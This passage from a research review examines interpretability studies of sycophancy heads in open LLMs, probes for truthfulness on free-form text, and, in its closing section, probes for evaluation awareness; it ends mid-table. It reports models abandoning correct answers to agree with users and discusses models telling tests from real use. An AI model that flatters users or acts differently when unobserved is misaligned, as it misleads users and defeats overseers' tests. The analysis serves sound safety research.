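In one of their questions, the correct answer is helium, labelled (D), and hydrogen is labelled (B). In the plain run, the model sees only the question and the options, and answers (D). In the opinion run, the user adds that they believe the answer is (B), and the model switches to (B). In the label-swapped run, the user states no opinion, but helium and hydrogen swap labels. The model again answers (B), which is now the correct answer.

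The answer changes from D to B in both runs, but for different reasons. A head that matters only in the opinion run probably processes the opinion, while one that matters in both runs probably helps to output whichever answer the model has computed.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues copied last-token activations from the plain run into one of the other two runs. They scored each patch with the rescaled logit difference from the Colosseum example, so a score of 1 means the patch fully restored the plain run's answer. Single heads score much lower than 1. In a version of the experiment with slightly different wording, the ten strongest early heads in Llama averaged 0.116.

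Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still did when the right option swapped letters or text with each wrong option. This removed questions where the model might have memorised a letter. They then kept only the questions where at least one wrong opinion changed the answer, which was 32.8% of the remaining questions for Llama. If several did, they used the one with the strongest effect.

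### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the opinion run, the effect began to rise around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

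Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. In layers 17 to 31, heads with a large effect in the opinion run also tended to have a large effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85). They call the strongest of these "answer retrieval heads". In layers 0 to 16, the two effects were weakly related (r = 0.26). The ten heads in these layers with the largest effects in the opinion run are the "opinion heads". Probes could read the user's wrong answer from the output of the opinion heads, but could not read the correct answer well.

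Patching the four strongest opinion heads in Llama reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because the researchers had kept only questions that the model had answered sycophantically. The signal was spread over more heads in the other two models, where patching ten heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Chen and colleagues also found that deleting a single head entirely in Llama raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it in the plain run by at most 6.

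The opinion heads seem to carry something like a pointer to the user's preferred answer, rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. This made the first question's wrong answer much more likely when the output came from an answer retrieval head, but the effect was only about a fifth as large with an opinion head. A pointer meaning "the answer the user named" would have little effect in a different prompt, because the user there named a different answer. Such a pointer also wouldn't need a letter, which makes it more plausible that the opinion heads work without lettered options.

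### What happens when the prompt changes

Chen and colleagues used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, for the test without options. The user stated a wrong answer in words, and the researchers ranked the early heads again. They did the same for three other kinds of prompt, all with lettered options.

| What the user does | What the model produces | Correlation of early heads' effects | Shared heads in the top ten |
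|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a trivia question | First token of a short answer | 0.85 | 8 |
| Names a wrong option after the model has answered | A letter | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong option without naming it | A letter | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" after the model has answered | A letter | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each prompt with the original lettered one. The last row compares two conversations with lettered options in which the user objects to the model's answer. In one, the user also names another option, and in the other, the user only expresses doubt, which Chen and colleagues call content-free pushback.

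Llama has 544 heads in layers 0 to 16, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. Overlaps of eight and four heads are both clearly more than coincidence. Content-free pushback seems to involve many different heads, but not an entirely separate mechanism. Two heads dropped out of each of the first three lists, which may be just the usual variation between samples.

The third row rules out simple copying as an explanation for the first two. When a user names "(B)" or "Athens", a head could pass the test by copying that answer from the prompt. But when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element, without using its name or letter, mostly the same heads mattered. Chen and colleagues also checked the ten opinion heads against standard measures for heads that copy repeated text, and none qualified.

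In content-free pushback, the user doesn't name another answer, so a model that gives in has to abandon its first answer and choose another itself. Some heads had a negative effect when the user named an option and a positive one when the user only expressed doubt. Probes on several of these heads could read the model's original, correct answer after the pushback. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer. This fits the evidence, but probes alone can't confirm it. Mistral showed a similar difference between the two kinds of pressure. Gemma couldn't be tested because it gave in to content-free pushback on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 examples.

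*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each existing sycophancy benchmark fixes whether the user states an opinion or pushes back without naming an answer, rather than testing both. Two benchmarks could therefore both report a sycophancy score while mostly measuring the effects of different attention heads.

### How free is the free-form test?

In these experiments, the kind of social pressure mattered more than the answer format, but the change in format was small. Only the trivia test had no lettered options, and it measured the first token of a short answer. The researchers included a question only after checking that Llama wrote the user's wrong answer. They didn't measure whether patching the heads changes anything the model writes after the first token, and the deletion results come from lettered questions.

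The wrong answer was also always in the prompt, either in the list of options on the lettered questions or in the user's statement on the trivia questions. A user who tells a chatbot "I thought it was further south" gives it no wrong answer to retrieve, so the model would have to come up with "Athens" by itself. The description test comes closest to this case, but the option it described was still on the list.

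Chen and colleagues' results also cover only questions where Llama gave in to a wrong opinion, so we learn little from them about the two-thirds of questions where it kept to the right answer under every wrong opinion. The selection also favours clear-cut cases. A trivia answer was included only if it matched the user's wrong answer and not the correct one. This rule would probably exclude replies that partly agree with the user and then correct them, which are where free-form text differs most from a lettered answer.

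The comparison across formats covers only the early heads. The late heads may be partly the same letter-handling heads that other researchers have found. Ranking heads on trivia questions could show how many of the late ones matter when there is no list of answer options. Some evidence suggests that they do, since inserting their output from one question into an unrelated trivia question made the first question's wrong answer more likely.

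Of the five tests of transfer, the opinion heads do well on the ranking test for short answers, and patching gives some evidence that they pass the intervention test on the first token. The size and prediction tests have not been settled.

Finally, nobody has tested the heads on the remaining combinations of pressure and answer format. Chen and colleagues tested content-free pushback with letter answers and stated opinions with short answers. They didn't test content-free pushback with short answers, or either kind of pressure with paragraph-length answers, and they acknowledge that extended dialogue may work differently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a fuller behavioural test, in which eleven models face nine lines of pushback and answer with an open restatement, a yes or no, or a forced choice. But the models are closed, so outsiders can't look for the heads.

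### Different comparisons find different heads

Earlier work had placed sycophancy later in the network. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer MMLU questions with only a capital letter. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the user's letter becoming the top-ranked answer around layer 19. Wang and colleagues concluded that late layers override what the model has learned.

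Chen and colleagues saw a similar late change with the logit lens in the same model, but patching showed that the opinion already mattered from about layer 12. The logit lens detects information only once it can raise the score of a token, here one of the four letters. A pointer to the user's answer can't do that yet. Someone who relied on letter scores alone would therefore miss the step most likely to carry over to free-form text.

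Wang and colleagues also used patching, but on whole layers. Patching Llama's last layer, layer 32, reduced sycophancy by 36%. Everything that influences the answer has to pass through the last layer, so this result can't show where the opinion entered or which heads brought it there. Their behavioural results support the idea that the wording of the pressure matters. Models gave in more often to "I believe" than to "They believe", by 13.6% on average, while the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference.

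*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite result. Pandey also used trivia questions without options. The user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", so the model only has to agree or disagree. Pandey made one list of heads whose output differs between right and wrong opinions, and another of heads whose output differs between true and false statements. Across twelve models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. Disabling the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging statements barely changed (from 69% to 70%).

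The two studies found heads with opposite effects on sycophancy because they compared different prompts. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which finds heads that carry what the user thinks. Disabling these heads makes a model less sycophantic because it removes the opinion the model would agree with. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which finds heads that carry information about whether the user is mistaken. Disabling those makes a model more sycophantic because it removes some of the information that leads the model to object.

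Pandey's result is less consistent than the Gemma figures suggest. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong opinion, and disabling the shared heads reduced its sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements was 50% before and after, the same as guessing, so the unchanged score can't show that its knowledge was unaffected.

The overlap also depends on the ranking method. In Llama 3.1 8B, 21 of the top 32 heads were shared when Pandey ranked them by how much their output differed between prompts, but only 3 of the top 15 were shared when Pandey ranked them by patching. If the measure can change the overlap this much within one model, a comparison between answer formats has to use the same measure for both.

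In Pandey's test of Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the output of 57 shared heads with its average changed sycophancy by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to 17. Other interventions on the same model had an effect, and Pandey suggests that large models have backup routes for the same information. If opinion heads have such backups in larger models, deleting a few of these heads may have little effect on either multiple-choice or free-form answers.

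A model can also use the same heads for different signals on different prompts. Pandey tested matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and found that many of the same heads ranked highly. But those heads wrote a direction into the residual stream that was nearly unrelated to the one for factual errors. The eight shared heads in the trivia test are therefore good evidence that the same components are involved, but they don't prove that they carry the same information.

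Some mechanisms, including the decision heads described in the previous section, seem to depend directly on the list of options. Sun and colleagues found that early heads read keywords in a misleading passage and change how the network represents the options, so that the decision heads attend to the wrong one. When they restored only the attention pattern of one decision head in Llama 3, the right answer's probability rose by 42.1 percentage points, nearly as much as when they restored the head's whole output (47.3 points). A misleading passage may well persuade a model in free-form text too, but it would have to do so through a somewhat different mechanism.

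### Pushback in longer replies

A model's written reply to "Are you sure?" often begins with an apology. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, looked for heads that raise the score of "Apologies" over "Yes" as the first word. About 4% of heads had a noticeable influence, and disabling them reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. But a model can apologise without changing its answer. Before any intervention, Llama 2 13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

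*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* provides better evidence about whole replies, because a judge compared each answer with a reference. Models answered TruthfulQA questions in their own words, and the user then expressed doubt without suggesting another answer. The researchers steered the heads that their probes had identified and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one.

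| | No steering | Random direction in heads | Probe direction in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.7% | 45.1% | 34.4% |

In Llama, a random direction produces about a third of the improvement, but the rest is substantial, so the heads can influence what this model says in free-form text. Nobody has checked whether they correspond to the pushback heads that Chen and colleagues found in a larger Llama model.

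The first word of a reply is a poor measure of whether the model gave in. In one example, the user asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. Even when steered, the model apologised and told the user they were right to question it, but it then repeated its correct answer, humans. A first-word score would have counted this reply as giving in.

These heads focus on the late part of the conversation, which includes the model's own apology as well as the user's doubt. When the model answers in a paragraph, its apology can therefore add to the pressure to change the answer. A model that answers with a single letter writes no apology, so an experiment with single-letter answers can't detect this effect.

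Free-form replies also include different kinds of sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected written replies to pushback on factual claims and on matters of opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on one kind of sycophantic reply detected that kind with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the other kind with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.70. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC on the other kind was 0.87 to 0.91. Baez and colleagues took the activations from the end of the conversation, so the probes may partly have detected the wording of the reply rather than its cause. Still, a mechanism found on science questions may not explain why the same Llama model gives in about politics, even if the format stays the same.

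A written reply can also flatter the user while getting the answer right, which a multiple-choice letter can't do. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for praising the user, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement were almost indistinguishable in early layers and clearly separate by layer 25. If the opinion heads work in a similar way, they may carry correct opinions as well as wrong ones. The user's opinion was always wrong in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so deleting the heads might also make a model ignore users who are right.

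Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that agreement and praise were separable in conversations with several rounds and no fixed template. However, they derived new directions from those conversations, so the result does not show that directions from short, templated prompts would have worked there.

The effect of pushback may even depend on the length of the reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, giving up a right answer and correcting a wrong one behave like results of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one also suppresses the other. When the model has enough room to reason, the two behaviors become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

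The pushback heads that Chen and colleagues found may therefore make the model change its answer whether or not the new answer is better. We can't tell from their experiment, because they kept only questions where the model started with the right answer and switched to a wrong one. Someone could test this by disabling the same heads on questions where the model's first answer is wrong, once with the model limited to a one-letter reply and once with it free to reason.

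## Can a probe trained on fixed answers read truth and knowledge in open-ended text?

A probe that separates true text from false would be most useful for long replies, because few users check every claim a chatbot makes. Long replies are also the hardest to collect training data for, because someone has to split each one into claims and look them up, while exam questions come with answers. Researchers therefore often train probes on short, fixed answers and hope they still work on longer text.

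### From simple statements to short answers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on MMLU questions, each paired once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and on TriviaQA questions with short answers that the model had written. The probes transferred to both, and they generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU.

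Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the trivia answers, keeping only those it rated as more likely true than false. Accuracy rose from 55.29% for all answers to 64.06% for the 80.26% that it kept. These figures imply that the probe removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which could be useful, though most of the wrong answers remained.

This is a fairly easy kind of transfer. The answer "Rome" is already in the text when the probe reads the activations, so the probe is only used to help judge it. The answers are also short, and Bao and colleagues list long answers among the cases they didn't test.

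In some models, even a small change of wording can make a probe fail. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. Still, if a probe fails to transfer in a small, old model, it may not fail in a more capable one.

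Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues got less encouraging results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained a probe on each of seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and tested it on the others. Probes transferred fairly well between general knowledge datasets but poorly between those and biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

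They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and more similar probes tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). But the word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. The model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a value of 0.4 would indicate substantial similarity.

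The models wrote their own answers in all seven datasets, so these failures come from a change of task, not a switch from lettered to free-form answers. If a probe fails on free-form text that also covers a new subject, the change of subject may be the cause. Testing the probe on the new subject in the old format would help separate the effects of subject and format.

### How several truth directions can coexist

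Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both a general representation of truth, as Bao and colleagues' results suggest, and separate ones for particular tasks. On their account, some directions in the activations track truth in every kind of text, some in a few kinds, and some in only one.

A small example shows why a probe might then miss the general direction. Suppose one number in the activations, g, is +1 for true text and −1 for false text on every subject. Another number, s, is +3 for true trivia answers and −3 for false ones. A simple probe trained on trivia weights each number by how far apart it puts true and false answers:

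score = 1 × g + 3 × s

The probe looks perfect on trivia, where true answers score +10 and false ones −10. In biographies, suppose s varies at random, regardless of truth, with a standard deviation of 3. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 9 to the score, while g separates true claims from false ones by only 2. The AUROC falls to about 0.56, even though g alone would sort every claim correctly. If s had the opposite meaning in a third kind of text, with −3 for true claims and +3 for false ones, the probe would rank every false claim above every true one.

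Ying and colleagues found all three patterns in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its earlier answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise.

The reversal appeared with statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labeled the true statements in this dataset as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had learned something about literal truth, but with the labels swapped.

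One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a single direction works for every kind of text in the training data. This doesn't show whether the direction would work on a kind of text left out of training, as free-form text would be for a probe trained only on fixed answers. When Azizian and colleagues left datasets out of training, their probes did badly on those datasets.

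The sycophancy dataset also uses lettered MMLU questions, while the five basic datasets contain statements. This difference in format might explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it. In the version of Llama 70B without chat training, probes trained on four of the basic kinds reached 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods inside the network.

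They also found a much better predictor of transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. If a and b are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, their measure is:

similarity = aᵀΣb / sqrt(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Across pairs of datasets, this formula explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, so a probe whose scores closely match that probe's will also do well. The formula can help explain why a probe failed to transfer, but it can't predict transfer to free-form text until someone has labelled enough free-form text to train the second probe.

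A direction that transfers widely may also have little to do with how the model produces its answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the odds of the correct answer against a plausible wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one kind of text raised the odds by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy, which factual questions don't involve.

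### From benchmarks to biographies

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and directly tested whether the probes transfer to long text. They used seven training benchmarks in three answer formats (short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice), so they could also compare the effect of changing the dataset with the effect of changing the format.

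A probe on the activations at the last token had an average AUROC of 0.79 on new datasets in the same format and 0.60 on datasets in a different format. The drop was larger, from 0.82 to 0.55, for a probe that uses how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own reply. This division probably depends a lot on the prompt's layout, which would explain the larger drop. The average fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 for a probe that uses a more compact set of features, summarising how much the model's internal signals vary. The format groups also differ in content, so the drops can't be attributed to format alone.

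Srey and colleagues asked models to write long texts about people, cities, books and other subjects. One language model split the replies into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was correct. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Biographies | Average of eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe, trained on benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Last-token probe, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.62 |
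| Probe on token probabilities at several layers, trained on benchmarks | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities, no training | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The first two rows use the same activations, so the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on benchmarks had learned the wrong direction for reading it. Someone who saw only the 0.55 might have concluded that the model doesn't represent whether its biographical claims are true.

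The biography probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 on the first set of biographies to 0.65 on one of the eight other sets, which contains biographies of different people and uses an almost identical prompt. The judge had reference texts for the first set but not for the others, so the probe may partly have learned how the first set was labelled.

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use such a probe. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it needs no labels. In Qwen and Llama, the best probe trained on benchmarks did about as well as the best method that requires no training, and in Gemma it did slightly worse. So something transferred to long text, but it may be little more than the uncertainty already visible in the model's output probabilities.

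Srey and colleagues also varied the length of the reply while keeping the answer options in the prompt, a comparison most studies skip. On two multiple-choice datasets, they asked models for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning didn't lower the models' accuracy, but the probes generally performed worst after one sentence of reasoning and recovered only partly with step-by-step reasoning. Probe performance therefore depends on how the model writes its answer, even when the options stay the same.

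### The same problems with freer reasoning

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the format in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems from GSM8K and told it to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They trained one set of probes to identify which step the model had reached, and another to predict, just before the final answer, whether that answer would be correct. They then removed the formatting instruction.

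The step probes still reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 in the best layers, compared with an average of 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The correctness probe performed much worse.

| Test problems | Reasoning format | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fixed steps | 0.87 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | Fixed steps | 0.73 |
| MMLU, many subjects | Fixed steps | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | Free | 0.60 |

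Removing the step labels from familiar problems hurt performance more than switching to harder mathematics with the labels kept, even though the format hardly changed. The model used "Step X:" without being asked in 64.5% of its free-form replies.

Some of the drop may come from reading the activations in the wrong place. The correctness probe uses the change in activations between the last step and the answer, but when a reply had no numbered steps, Sun and colleagues used paragraph breaks, line breaks or the ends of sentences instead. These positions can't be entirely wrong, because the step probes worked there. It seems more likely that the model represents its progress through a problem similarly in both formats, while the signs of a mistake depend more on how it writes the solution. The experiment covers only one small model, so this may not be true in general.

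### What a reader could tell from the answer itself

If a model's wrong answers were mostly unfinished sentences, a probe could predict errors very accurately by detecting that a sentence is incomplete. But anyone could make the same predictions by reading the text, without looking inside the network.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case like this. They asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether the conclusion was correct. They also built a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. They tested both the probes and the classifier on new logical structures.

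| How the answers were labelled | Ten visible features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Matching keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language model judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language model judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the probe with the visible features didn't improve on the features alone. Villuri and colleagues explain that these models fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. Larger models rarely do that, and a fluent biography with a wrong date of birth looks much like one with the right date, so visible features would probably be less informative for them.

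The labels can also be misleading. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the answers correct, while the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Longer answers are more likely to include the right keywords, so a probe that detects length will seem to detect correctness, even on new problems if they are scored the same way. Testing a probe on new data is therefore not enough. Researchers also need to know how well someone could predict the labels by reading the answers. The same applies to probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested.

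Villuri and colleagues then removed the visible clues by having models answer only YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were wrong. A probe on its activations separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. This knowledge was not entirely hidden, because the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. The logit for YES was always higher, but usually by less when the conclusion was wrong. Moving the threshold for a YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

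In the 8B model, the probe's advantage over the logits was only 0.008. The model got 94.3% right when the scorer compared only the logits of YES and NO, but 84.8% when it wrote freely, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word. A gap between what a model stores and what it writes can therefore have a simple cause, such as replies that leave out the expected words.

The probe also succeeded partly because many wrong conclusions were implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises, a probe still reached 0.817. On conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises therefore comes from these cases.

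### Read, selected and generated

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, argue that models encode far more knowledge of mythology than appears in their writing. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and identified the figure who fills each role in ten mythologies, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. They tested 18 open models in three ways.

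First, they gave the model a sentence such as "Ukko embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a probe to identify the culture from the activations at the name. Second, they asked the model for the Finnish sky god and listed the ten cultures' sky gods as options. Third, they asked the same question without options.

| | Probe | Selection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
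| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Guessing would score 0.10 on the first two tests. Chelombitko and colleagues interpret the averages as successive stages, with most of the knowledge retained until the model has to generate a name. They conclude that the model fails at decoding, the step that turns internal representations into words.

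But the probe and the free question test different knowledge. The probe has to identify the culture from the name Ukko, while the free question gives the culture and asks for the name. Many people could recognise Ukko as Finnish without being able to name a single Finnish god, and we wouldn't conclude that they had recalled the name but failed to say it. The probe's prompt also contained the name, so the experiment can't show that the network had retrieved it when the model was answering the free question.

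Spelling alone is also often enough to identify a name's culture. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters was right 60% of the time. The probe did better, at 79%, but much of its accuracy may come from how Finnish or Japanese names are spelled.

Selection is closer to the probe than to generation, because the model again only has to work out which name is Finnish. It doesn't need to know about sky gods, since every option is a sky god. In five of the 18 models, including Gemma 4 31B, selection was also more accurate than the probe, so the probe can't be measuring the total knowledge from which selection and generation draw.

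Scoring makes the open-ended question even harder. The answer key gives Thor as the supreme sky god of Norse mythology, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief Norse sky god is Odin. A model that writes "Odin" gets no credit. In the multiple-choice version, Thor is the only Norse option, so the same model would probably choose him and be marked right.

The wrong answers tended to be refusals, hedges or another figure from the right mythology. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If decoding replaced lesser-known gods with famous ones, a model should keep writing a name like "Zeus", even when asked about a Finnish god. These errors look more like those of a model that doesn't firmly remember the name than one that remembers it and writes something else.

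Better evidence suggests that models store some of the missing names. Chelombitko and colleagues asked each question in English and in a language associated with the culture, such as Finnish or modern Greek. Counting a name as recovered if either language worked raised the recovery rate 8 percentage points above that of the better single language. They checked on a subset of the models that extra English wordings didn't account for the gain. The models could clearly produce these names, but the English questions didn't elicit them. However, 8 points is much less than the 41-point gap between selection and generation.

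The task is easier when the options are visible, which can therefore explain most of that larger gap, although the experiment doesn't rule out a decoding failure. A fairer test would train a probe on the free question, at the last token before the model answers, and check whether it can pick out the right god from the ten. The prompt would then contain no name for the probe to recognise. This test would still need a control, because a probe could learn that questions about Finland usually have "Ukko" among their answers.

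### KAPPA

If a model stores the right answer but gives a wrong one, changing its activations might fix the error. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) proposes a method for this called KAPPA. It trains two probes on the activations just before a model answers a multiple-choice question. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

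Each probe gives one score per option. Suppose the knowledge probe gives (A) 1 and (B) 3, while the prediction probe gives (A) 3 and (B) 1. The model is about to answer (A), although the knowledge probe gives (B) the higher score from the same activations. KAPPA changes the activations so that the prediction scores also become 1 for (A) and 3 for (B), while altering everything else as little as possible.

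How much this could help depends on how often the knowledge probe beats the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy was 19.6 percentage points higher than the model's on TruthfulQA and 29.3 points higher on questions about age from BBQ, a test of social bias. On science questions from MMLU, it was only 0.2 points higher.

Park and colleagues interpret the large gaps as knowledge that the model fails to use, but the probe may instead have learned patterns in each test's correct answers. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", which Llama chose in only 13% to 27% of cases and the probe chose in 38% to 51%. Training on BBQ could teach a probe that this option is often right, even if the model did not know the answer to the particular question. Chandak and colleagues found a similar weakness in TruthfulQA when they left out the questions. The gap is smallest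 on tests of ordinary knowledge, where such patterns are probably less useful.

Free-form questions are a good way to separate these explanations because they have no "undetermined" option to favour and no list of answers to compare. Park and colleagues applied an adjustment learned on multiple choice to free-form TruthfulQA, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. They present this as evidence that the method generalises to free-form text.

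A gain of 2.5 points is small enough that it matters how many answers changed in each direction. On a test of 800 questions, that is 20 more correct answers. The gain would be convincing if 20 wrong answers became right and none became wrong. If 120 became right and 100 became wrong, the net gain would still be 20, but its standard error would be about 15, so chance could easily explain it.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from stored answers. The probes' directions represent options in a list, and it is unclear what moving along them does when there is no list. It might make the model more cautious, which would help on a test full of popular misconceptions. The gain is also only about an eighth of the knowledge probe's lead on the multiple-choice version. If KAPPA let the model use the knowledge the probe found, and that knowledge were equally available in free-form text, we would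 expect a larger improvement.

The result is therefore compatible with Park and colleagues' reading but gives it little support. Comparing KAPPA with a random change of the same size would help, like the random directions in the experiment on steering sycophancy heads. Checking which answers improve would also help. If KAPPA makes a model express what it already knows, the gains should fall mainly on questions where the knowledge probe was right and the model's multiple-choice answer was wrong.

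## Do evaluation-awareness probes detect a test, or the layout of a test?

We can learn little from a safety test if the model behaves differently once the test is over. To do that on purpose, a model would have to distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some researchers look for this ability by training a probe to separate test questions from real user requests, using the same kind of probe that others use to detect truth.

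Evaluation-awareness probes can often distinguish test questions from user requests. As Devbunova (2026) notes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, earlier researchers found that the probes also work on datasets left out of their training, and that the signal grows predictably with model size from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. These results don't establish that models know when someone is testing them, because test questions also look different from user requests. Many have lettered options and most follow a fixed template, whereas users write things like "can u fix this code". A probe that had learned only to recognise a template would separate the two very well.

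Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided this problem in training. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and took the average difference in activations as their probe direction. In six open models, this direction separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer, though it was below 0.5 in some layers. But MASK questions differ from chat messages in layout as well as purpose, so the test of the probe still has the same problem.

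### Separating layout from purpose

Devbunova gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct four sets of prompts, varying independently whether a prompt came from a test and whether it was laid out like one. The benchmark tests are questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K. The casual requests are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rewritten requests are suitable ShareGPT messages that another language model turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. If a user had asked why bread needs salt, the new version might ask for the main function of salt in bread and list four answers. The casual tests are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can follow a dialogue.

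The standard probe was trained to distinguish benchmark tests from casual requests, the usual comparison. The paired probe was trained on all four sets, so it could not classify them correctly by layout alone. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
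| Casual requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |

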